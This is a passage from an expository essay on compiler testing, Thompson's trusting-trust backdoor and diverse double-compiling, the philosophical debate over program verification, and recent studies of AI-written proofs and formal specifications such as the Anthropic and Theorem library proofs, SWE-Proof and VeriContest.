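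Such bugs were rare in the newest versions tested. In a run of a million random programs, the compilers GCC 4.5.0 and LLVM 2.8 mistranslated 0.0054% and 0.0002% respectively, though one older LLVM version reached 7.5%. Developers had already fixed many bugs that Csmith found, so these rates may make the compilers look more reliable than they are. Still, when an AI-written program fails, the fault is far more likely to be in the program than in a mature compiler.

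CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six mistranslation bugs in CompCert's front end, which first processes the source code and was not covered by the proof. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the target processor, which the proof relied on. The description omitted the limit on numbers stored in a 16-bit instruction field, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large to fit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error.

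Six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer generate a program that the development version mistranslated. The proof had evidently prevented such errors in the parts of the compiler it covered.

Later methods need only one compiler. In 2014 Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su ran programs on a chosen input, deleted code that the run had not used, and compiled the shortened programs. The output on the same input should not change. The method found more than a hundred bugs in GCC and LLVM, and can detect a mistake that every compiler shares. Csmith also needed checking. According to Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), the Frama-C code analyser showed that some development versions of Csmith generated programs with undefined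 behaviour, although these "compiled and ran fine".

### Backdoors in the compiler

Random tests are unlikely to find a deliberately hidden fault. Thompson described how to change a C compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added a second. When the altered compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result. The attacker can then restore the original source code, and every later compiler built with the altered one will still carry the backdoor, even though it appears in no source code.

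Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect users from untrusted software, and that the same attack could work through an assembler or the processor's own microcode. The point also applies to proofs about source code. Silva and Pereira (2025) observe in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that CompCert's guarantees are void if someone has tampered with the CompCert executable.

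David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a reply that Henry Spencer first suggested. Suppose A is the executable of a compiler that its developers built by compiling its source code s with the same compiler. To test A with a second compiler, T:

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, X. X and A will usually consist of different machine code, but X should translate programs in the way that s prescribes.
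2. Compile s with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, X and A apply the same translation rules to s, so Y should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y will lack it and the two will not match.

The method assumes that T can compile s and has no backdoor that affects these steps. The compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input, and the computer and the comparison tool must be trustworthy. Silva and Pereira object that a backdoor could survive if both compilers carry it. Wheeler replies that an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler used in the test, and that the defender can choose these after the attack. Shared accidental mistakes matter less here than in N-version programming, because a backdoor that copies itself is very unlikely to arise by chance.

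A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that his test would not usually detect this kind of behaviour.

The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, have used the method. They got identical results on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this only limited additional assurance, because the three systems shared so much software.

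## Can a running program be proved correct?

A type checker proves a limited fact about every run of a program. Program verification applies the same kind of reasoning to any requirement that someone can write in logic, such as the two sorting conditions. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces the idea to proofs that Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann wrote about small programs. Since the 1970s, critics have argued that such proofs cannot give people the confidence in real software that the word "proof" implies. For most of that time, the proofs were also too expensive for nearly everyone. AI systems can now write them in huge quantities, which weakens some of the critics' arguments but not others.

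### A proof that a function finds the largest number

Researchers often state what they want to prove as a *Hoare triple*, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{A} C {B}

This means that if condition A holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then condition B holds afterwards. A is the *precondition* and B is the *postcondition*.

The code below should find the largest of n numbers. Programmers usually count positions from zero, so the list runs from a[0] to a[n−1].

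```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m: m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition is n ≥ 1, since an empty list has no largest number. The postcondition is that m is in the list and no number in the list is larger than m. If m didn't have to be in the list, code that always set m to a trillion would count as correct for any list of smaller numbers.

The loop is the difficult part, because the number of rounds depends on n. The usual solution is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the first round and that every round preserves. Here it is

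1 ≤ i ≤ n, and m is the largest of the first i numbers.

For the list [2, 5, 4], the values develop like this:

| Rounds completed | i | First i numbers | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2, 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 5, 4 | 5 |

The proof for all lists has four steps:

1. Before the loop, i is 1 and m is a[0], the only number examined so far. The precondition ensures that 1 ≤ n, so the invariant holds.
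2. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a round, with i < n. If a[i] is larger than m, the code copies it into m. It is then larger than all the earlier numbers too, because none of them exceeded the old m. If a[i] is not larger, m stays the same. Either way, m is now the largest of the first i + 1 numbers. The code then adds 1 to i, which makes the invariant true again, and i is still at most n because it was less than n before.
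3. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. By the invariant it is at most n, so i = n and m is the largest of all n numbers.
4. The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one in every round and cannot go below zero.

Suppose a programmer instead sets both m and i to 0 at the start, so that the loop examines every number. This version passes every test on a list that contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for [−3, −1]. An attempt to prove it correct fails because nothing guarantees that the starting 0 is in the list.

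Most of these steps are routine, and software can check them. Finding the invariant takes more insight. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the work, but users still often have to supply invariants and other hints, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny's developers have built a tool that uses a language model to suggest these hints.

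The proof covers all 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, as well as lists of every other length. The 18 sorting tests described earlier supported such a conclusion only if we also assumed a uniformity hypothesis and a regularity hypothesis. The proof replaces both assumptions with reasoning about the code.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies to an idealised computer, where integers can be any size and nothing but the program changes the list. Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of binary search in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025). Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range, at position (low + high)/2. People had informally proved it correct for integers of unlimited size. But if low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.4 billion, the sum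 can overflow a 32-bit integer and come out negative, so the program looks for an entry at a position that doesn't exist.

The *trusted base* is everything that a proof relies on without proving it:

- **The proof checker's kernel**, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step. A fault in it could let a false statement through.
- **Axioms**, which the kernel accepts without proof. Most proof assistants also let users mark an unfinished step as true and return to it later, and Wayne warns that such a marker can survive into code that then "passes".
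- **The translation** between the program in the proof and the one that runs. If the proof is about source code, this includes the compiler.
- **The hardware**, which has to carry out instructions as its manual describes.
- **The environment**, such as the operating system, the available memory and any other programs that can change the same data.

The Ethereum Foundation has listed the assumptions behind a set of proofs, written in the proof language Lean, about a virtual machine called SP1. The usual assumptions are that Lean's kernel, the extraction of the code and the authors' translation of a processor specification are all correct. The more unusual ones concern the consistency of memory, certain lookup tables and the mechanism that joins separately proved parts.

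A proof that the checker is correct must itself be checked, which seems to start an infinite regress. McCarthy's practical answer is that a checker is a single program that many people use, so it can justify far more human effort than an ordinary program. It can also check proofs about itself. McCarthy admits that this is not conclusive, but thinks a bug is unlikely to take the one form that makes a checker wrongly approve itself.

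Researchers can also shrink the trusted base by proving properties of the machine code directly, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover the whole behaviour of a Linux process running a common type of 64-bit x86 program. x86 is the processor family in most PCs and servers. The proof still relies on a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux.

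### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from the fact that mathematicians' proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's work.

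In their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, and referees read it. Others restate the result in their own words, generalise it and use it in different fields. A theorem that survives this process is probably true, and if it is false, somebody is likely to notice.

By contrast, nobody reads program proofs or borrows ideas from them. Even a small program can need a proof with dozens of pages of tedious, shallow steps. De Millo and colleagues conclude that people can only believe such a proof "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". The problem is worse for production software, because its requirements are enormous and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll alone involved more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues argue that when a programmer changes one line, there is no reason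 to expect the old proof to help with the new version.

De Millo and colleagues also consider what would happen if computers could verify programs automatically. A programmer submits a 300-line program to a verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but not how safe it is or what happens outside its limits. The researchers fear a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. Their example is Euclid, a language designed for verification, whose developers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

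McCarthy replied that program verification is a branch of applied mathematics, not sociology. Researchers had assumed from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, so they planned to have computers check them. Computer checking answers the argument about undetected mistakes. A proof checker would have rejected Kempe's proof, because the faulty step does not follow from the steps before it.

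De Millo and colleagues anticipated automatic checking and asked what could justify faith in the verifier. The best answer uses their own account, in which trust comes from a social process. Experts read, criticise and reimplement a checker's kernel, and use it on thousands of unrelated proofs. The kernel therefore goes through that process even if the individual proofs do not, and confidence in it carries over to every proof it accepts.

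The 1979 paper has always provoked strong reactions. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a book of classic papers, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

### Algorithms and physical machines

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer set aside the social argument and argued that verification was impossible in principle. An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish its properties with certainty. A program, in Fetzer's sense, makes a physical machine do something, and what the machine will do is an empirical question that logic cannot answer with certainty, like whether a bridge will hold. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

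In the code for finding the largest number, for example, a fault in a memory chip could change m after the second round. The result may then be wrong, although all four steps of the proof are still valid.

Fetzer was attacking Hoare's 1969 claim that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise repeated the claim in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that both Barwise and Fetzer had overlooked Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" was ambiguous. If it means the machine's physical surroundings, Fetzer is right that deduction cannot settle what will happen. If it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, Hoare is right, but the usefulness of the result depends on how accurate the description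 is.

Fetzer's more thoughtful critics mostly accepted his premise but denied that it mattered much. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise describes, broke the computer down into logic gates. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the logical operation "and", but the difference is very small. Rejecting any useful connection between the two would mean rejecting physical science, which also applies mathematics to imperfect objects. They therefore gave up the claim to mathematical certainty and defended verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions.

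John Dobson and Brian Randell accused verification's supporters of overselling it, and Fetzer of confusing the reasons a program works with people's reasons for believing that it does. A proof gives people reasons to believe a program works, by showing that certain kinds of error are impossible. They thought the claim that a program will execute correctly can be refuted but never proved, much as Popper held for scientific theories.

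Barwise described a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people confuse a mathematical model with the thing it represents. People can learn about the world from theorems about a model if the model fits, and the evidence that it fits must always come from outside mathematics. For computers this evidence is unusually good, because engineers designed the machines and know in detail how they work.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that physicists derive theorems about planets and black holes in the same way. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people did claim this, including McCarthy, whose 1989 draft gives the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But the same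 draft lists the machine, its manual, the compiler, the verifier and the specification as things that might be wrong, and nobody could find all of those faults without running anything.

Fetzer was therefore right that no proof can make a machine's behaviour certain. Verification can still be valuable, because hardware faults are rare compared with programming errors. McCarthy remarks that users would be much better off if machine error were the usual cause of software failure.

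### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asks whether a correctness proof for the warning system would have prevented the false alarm.

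In Smith's account, programmers settle on a model of the problem before they write anything, and this model leaves some things out. Automatic traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by the metal in them, so they often miss bicycles. The programmers then express both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. Smith calls this "relative consistency" and objects to computer scientists calling it correctness, because it doesn't show whether the model fits the world.

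The designers at Thule had not considered the moon. They would have left it out of a formal specification too, so a valid proof would have shown only that the program matched the incomplete specification. Simulations have the same weakness, because the people who build them make the same assumptions. Smith thinks that only actual use can test whether those assumptions match the world. That was a frightening conclusion in 1985, when the United States was planning a missile-defence system with an estimated ten million lines of code that nobody could test in a real war.

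Smith is describing what Krentsel and colleagues call the model gap between M and W. In practice, this is a more serious problem than the one Fetzer raised. A random hardware fault affects one machine at one moment, so running the same program on a second machine will usually expose it. But the moon would have caused a false alarm in every copy of the warning system, even on perfect hardware, each time it rose over the radar.

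In his reply to Fetzer, McCarthy distinguished two kinds of specification, using the example of an airport program that tells pilots when to land. An *illocutionary* specification covers only what the program receives and sends, for example that it never clears a plane to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. A *perlocutionary* specification covers the intended effect, in this case that the planes land safely. Proving that requires a theory of how well the sensors work and whether the pilots obey. McCarthy saw no special obstacle here, since applying mathematics always depends on theories of the world.

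Barwise largely agreed with Smith that the difficult part is predicting what users will believe, want and do, and that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Smith conceded to the verifiers that trying to write a proof forces programmers to spell out how they understand the problem, and that they often find mistakes while doing so.

### Where people have found bugs in verified software

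The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of C, and verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about two lines of code verified per person per working day. In 1979, when no comparable result existed, De Millo and colleagues wrote of the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task.

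The verified kernel's developers still test it. Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, told Paulson that they test the parts that the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test timing, and whether the verified functions are what users expected. Paulson interprets the evidence, which includes the compiler CompCert, as showing that people do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

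Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar result in 2017 when they examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct.

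A more recent case is lean-zip, a compression program that its developers wrote and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) reported that fuzzing lean-zip, or running it automatically on huge numbers of unusual inputs, exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for its data. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. John Regehr (2026), one of the creators of Csmith, compared the report to fuzzing CompCert some 15 years earlier.

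That bug did not affect the kernel that checks proofs, but proof checkers can also have faults. A *soundness bug* lets someone prove a false statement, from which any other statement follows. At one recent count, 74 reports labelled as soundness bugs in the proof assistant Agda were closed and nine were still open. Lean's kernel had no widely known open fault in early 2026. However, Lean can run arbitrary code while it processes a file, so a malicious file might interfere with the check even if the kernel has no errors. Wayne considers prover bugs a far rarer cause of failures in verified code than proving the wrong property or relying on a false assumption.

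This pattern is partly true by definition. If a proof is valid, any remaining bug must lie in the specification, the assumptions or the trusted base. The evidence is still informative, since faulty checkers or badly inaccurate models of programming languages would have caused many failures in verified code. But the verified systems were mostly small and experts had spent years on them, so the systems' record may not carry over to proofs that an AI produces in bulk.

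Companies can also make a system sound more thoroughly verified than it is. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) followed up a report of five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which promotes its work as high-assurance. Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith and published a long response on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Whoever is right, customers need to know which functions a proof covers and which properties it establishes.

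### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The theorems are narrower than many reports implied by describing the libraries as verified.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Developers write short test programs that pass a string of bytes to some of a library's functions, and OSS-Fuzz looks for inputs that make them crash. The project turned these test programs into formal specifications. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes them, Claude's proofs cover 239 such programs and establish roughly this for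 each:

For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally in the modelled environment, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code, and the program stops if the condition is false. The modelled environment consists of a RISC-V processor and parts of Linux.

Fuzzing could not have established the same thing, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of this size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

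But this is only the kind of property an implicit oracle checks. If one of the libraries contained a sorting function that returned its input unchanged, the proof could still succeed. The proofs also cover only the functions that the test programs call, and only the ways they call them. Most computers don't have RISC-V processors, so most users run machine code that the proofs don't cover. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

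OpenNET describes a stronger result from the same project, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. The theorem requires the code to do what the standard specifies, not just to avoid crashing.

### Which objections survive cheap proofs?

The project comes close to the scene that De Millo and colleagues imagined in 1979. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Reading one line per second without stopping would take nearly six years. De Millo and colleagues predicted that the message would never be "VERIFIED", but that message now appears for real software. Proofs too long for people to read turned out to be usable as long as a trustworthy program checks them.

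The objection that proofs take too much work is also much weaker now. In 1979 a change to one line could waste years of work on a proof, whereas an AI can now try to repair the proof overnight. Demand for verification has grown too. Hoare conceded in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems that verification was meant to solve. Anthropic argues that ordinary defences are now insufficient because AI systems can easily find and exploit bugs.

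Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. This is a great advantage over tests, where retrying until a program passes can leave many wrong programs among those accepted. If the kernel is sound and the specification stays fixed, no program that violates the specification can get a proof, so f in the earlier Bayes formula is zero. Every accepted program then meets its specification, even if most of the AI's attempts fail.

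Other parts of the 1979 paper have aged well. Gavran's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) re-examines its arguments in light of AI coding. According to Aktagon's summary of that essay (2026, same title), the strongest argument is that reliability also depends on peer review, reuse of proven designs, layers of defence and sensible economic choices. Gavran rejects the fear that a "VERIFIED" stamp would make engineers careless, because it assumes the worst about them. This dismissal seems too quick. People who relied on a proof that took 20 person-years usually knew exactly what it covered, but a developer who gets one from an AI in an afternoon may not. If kirancodes had treated the proof as a reason not to test, the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime would have been easy to miss.

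De Millo and colleagues also valued proofs because they help people understand why something is true. Nobody learns much from 600,000 lines of machine-written steps. That lack of explanation matters little to someone who only wants a library not to crash, but more to the programmer who has to change it later. A short specification and a few well-chosen invariants, like the one for the largest number, can explain a program even if no one reads the rest of the proof.

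Fetzer's argument never depended on how hard proofs are to produce, so making them easier doesn't affect it. Easier proofs do let people prove more of what they used to assume. Zellic and V12 no longer have to trust a compiler, and verified processor designs could reduce the reliance on the hardware manual, though some assumption about physical components will always remain.

Smith's argument is now the most important of the three. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their example supports the argument. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model rewrite one of the company's software kits in formal languages, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. However, a proof about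 the rewritten version applies to the original code only if the AI translated it faithfully, and the same AI may also have chosen what to prove.

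## How can a verified program still be the wrong program?

A faulty specification can lead a verifier to accept a wrong program. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, the verifier accepts a function that always returns an empty list. The proof is valid and covers every possible input.

### How specifications go wrong

A specification can be missing, too weak, too strong, or wrong about what people want. In the last row of this table, the users want numbers in ascending order.

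| Specification of the sorting function | Fault | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the types | Absent | Accepts any function that finishes without crashing |
| The output is in order | Too weak | Accepts the function that returns an empty list |
| Each number is larger than the one before; the output has exactly the input's elements | Too strong | Rejects even a correct sort, since nothing can meet this on [2, 1, 2] |
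| Each number is no larger than the one before; the output has exactly the input's elements | Mistaken | Accepts a function that sorts backwards and rejects a correct one |

A faithful specification allows exactly the input-output pairs that people intended. One that is too weak allows some unwanted pair, one that is too strong forbids some acceptable pair, and a mistaken one does both. Researchers use "sound" and "complete" to mean not too weak and not too strong, but they disagree about which word means which. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if it is not too weak, whereas *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a specification complete.

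A postcondition that is too strong usually comes to light because the proof fails and someone investigates. If the postcondition is too weak, the verifier reports success. A precondition, by contrast, can hide a fault by being too strong. If the sorting function's precondition requires a list without repeats, the verifier accepts the faulty function that drops repeats, because the proof no longer covers the lists on which that function fails. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a precondition that is too weak. A correct binary search can't be verified unless its precondition requires a sorted list, because the method relies on the order.

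If no input can satisfy the precondition, the verifier accepts any program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a mathematical example in which an AI system had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

An AI can also write a good specification of the wrong system. A benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude returned essentially the textbook version of etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code.

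### What one "verified" figure can hide

Developers of AI systems that write verified code often report the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this figure hides three different properties:

- The verifier accepts the program.
- At least one postcondition refers to a separately written specification.
- That specification captures what the task requires.

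In one existing method, an AI writes a program in Dafny, verifies it there and converts it to Python. In a test of this method, Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two other benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those, respectively, had such a postcondition.

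The likely cause was an example in the prompt that the researchers had copied from the original method. It showed a function with no postcondition, followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes such results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. So for most of the programs, the verifier had shown little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

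Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification can fail their check without being empty. A programmer might write "the result equals 2x" directly in the program, which is a complete requirement for a doubling function but fails the check. Conversely, a program passes if its postcondition refers to a separate condition that is always true. Stronger evidence of empty specifications is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all. Most of the code was still good, with 92.6% of all attempts passing the benchmark's tests and 77.4% passing an extended set, but the proofs added almost nothing to the evidence from testing.

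The researchers' system writes a separate specification for every component and rejects any proof not tied to that specification. Of its 1,080 fully verified solutions to a set of Rust problems, 124 (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On harder problems from the practice site LeetCode, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. A specification that is too weak could cause such a failure, as could an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that feeds inputs to the program, or in the tests. The study did not establish how often each of these was the cause.

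Of the 1,316 LeetCode solutions that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed stricter checks of the specification itself. That is about 35% of the 1,545 verified programs.

### Formal specifications for real bug reports

Contest problems carefully describe the required output, whereas users who report bugs often describe only a symptom. *SWE-Proof* adds formal specifications to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the limits of the plot from a simplified outline. The specification requires the calculated box to contain every point of the outline and, to rule out boxes that are too large, requires each of the four sides to touch at least one point.

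An AI agent wrote these specifications after seeing the bug report, the developer's fix and the hidden tests. Verifying a whole library would have been impractical, so each specification covers only the functions that the fix changes, and the proof takes certain facts about other functions as axioms. The researchers accepted a specification only after several checks:

- The developer's fix, rewritten in the verifier's language, had to satisfy it.
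- The old code with the bug had to violate it.
- So did most copies of the fix with one small change, as in mutation testing.
- AI auditors looked for correct programs that it rejected and wrong programs that it accepted.
- At least 100,000 generated inputs compared the rewritten fix with the real Python code.

The comparison with the Python code is evidence rather than proof, and the researchers say so.

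Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of 500 tasks according to SWE-bench's usual tests. An AI auditor then wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the developer's fix, which reduced the share to 58.2%. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. The paper gives this as 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the share of all 500 tasks. Using PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues found differences in a similar share of patches, 29.6%, but could not say whether many of those differences were errors. The 31.5% therefore measures how often the AI's patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes, not how often they were wrong. It also came from additional tests, not formal proofs.

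When the researchers gave Claude the correct specification, the share of solved tasks rose to 95.1%, averaged over three verifiers. Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions matter. Telling Claude only which files and functions to change raised the score to 88.2% in the main experiment and to about 92% in repeat runs, so the content of the specification added roughly four to seven points. Some of this further gain may have come from information missing from the bug report. The researchers screened out specifications that gave away the code of the fix, but a full statement of the required behaviour inevitably settles details that the report left open, such as what to return for an impossible date.

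Specifications in structured English raised the score on the usual tests even further, to 97.8%, but the figure fell to 80.0% when patches that an auditor could distinguish from the developer's fix were counted as failures. With formal specifications, also requiring a proof lowered the score by only 0.9 points. The researchers conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. However, the two groups faced different checks. Patches written from English specifications had to match the developer's fix on every input the auditor tried, while the others had to satisfy the formal specification, which may allow behaviour that differs from the developer's.

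Writing its own specification did not help Claude. It solved 83.8% to 85.6% of the tasks with one, depending on the verifier, and 85.0% without one. In a separate experiment, Claude wrote a specification and a sample program that satisfied it, but no patch. A panel of AI auditors accepted 56% of these specifications on average. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered too few of the functions involved in the issue. For example, if a program sorts customer names wrongly both on screen and on printed labels, a patch could satisfy a specification that covers only the screen without fixing the labels.

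Claude's success also varied between runs. Over four runs with one of the verifiers, it wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the tasks, never for 28%, and in some runs but not others for the remaining 49%.

*SWE-Proof* also reports that 92% of specifications failed the audit when Claude's patch did not solve the task, compared with 51% when it did. These rates can't describe the same specifications as the 56%. With about 85% of tasks solved, the overall failure rate would be

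0.85 × 0.51 + 0.15 × 0.92 ≈ 0.57,

so only 43% would have passed. The failure rates come from the experiment in which Claude wrote a patch as well as a specification, and a stronger AI judge carried out at least part of that audit. Either difference could explain the lower pass rate. The link between bad specifications and unsolved tasks may partly reflect difficulty, since a hard task can cause both. It is more striking that half of the specifications failed even when the patch passed its tests. In those cases, a proof that the program met its specification was weak evidence that it met the request.

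Some changes do not fit this kind of specification. When the researchers applied their method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, no verifier could handle 22 of them. Most of those 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, which does not affect the values that functions compute.

### How to test a specification

People can test a specification with example inputs and outputs, much as they test a program, and they can do so before the program is written. A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct output and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. Lahiri proposes making wrong outputs by altering correct ones, then scoring a specification by the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

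For a sorting function with the input [2, 1, 2], the results might look like this:

| Specification | [1, 2, 2] (right) | [ ] | [1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [2, 1, 2] | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 1 of 4 |
| In order, same length as the input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 3 of 4 |
| In order, exactly the input's elements | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 4 of 4 |

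This method can find faults that experts miss. Lahiri's example is an AI-written specification for a function that finds the elements shared by two lists. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The specification must also require every shared element to appear in the result.

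Xie and colleagues used negative examples on a larger scale while building VeriContest, a set of 1,006 contest problems with formal specifications. They generated an average of about 2,250 negative examples per problem by running deliberately faulty programs and altering correct outputs. These exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak, although human experts had already reviewed them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not rule out negative numbers other than −1.

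A specification may contain formulas that a computer can't execute directly, such as one that begins "for every position i". Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, to turn such formulas into executable code, provided that each "for every" covers a limited range. Their examples come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors try to "hack" each other's solutions by finding inputs that break them. The precondition should reject any hack that the site rejects as an invalid input, and the postcondition should reject any wrong answer that a competitor's program gives to a valid hack.

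Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models tested on 581 Codeforces problems, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of them. Negative examples lowered some scores considerably. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8% with both positive and negative examples, but would have scored 76.6% on positive examples alone.

Models in these studies were much better at writing programs than at specifying them. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a working Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but correct specifications for only 57.16%. Xie and colleagues suggest that models have seen far fewer formal specifications than programs in their training data. If so, newer models may narrow the difference.

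Asking an AI to review a specification is a weaker check than running executable tests on it. The tests showed that 191 of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications were wrong, but the model approved 49 of these as a reviewer. Since the same model wrote and judged them, it may have repeated some of its misreadings.

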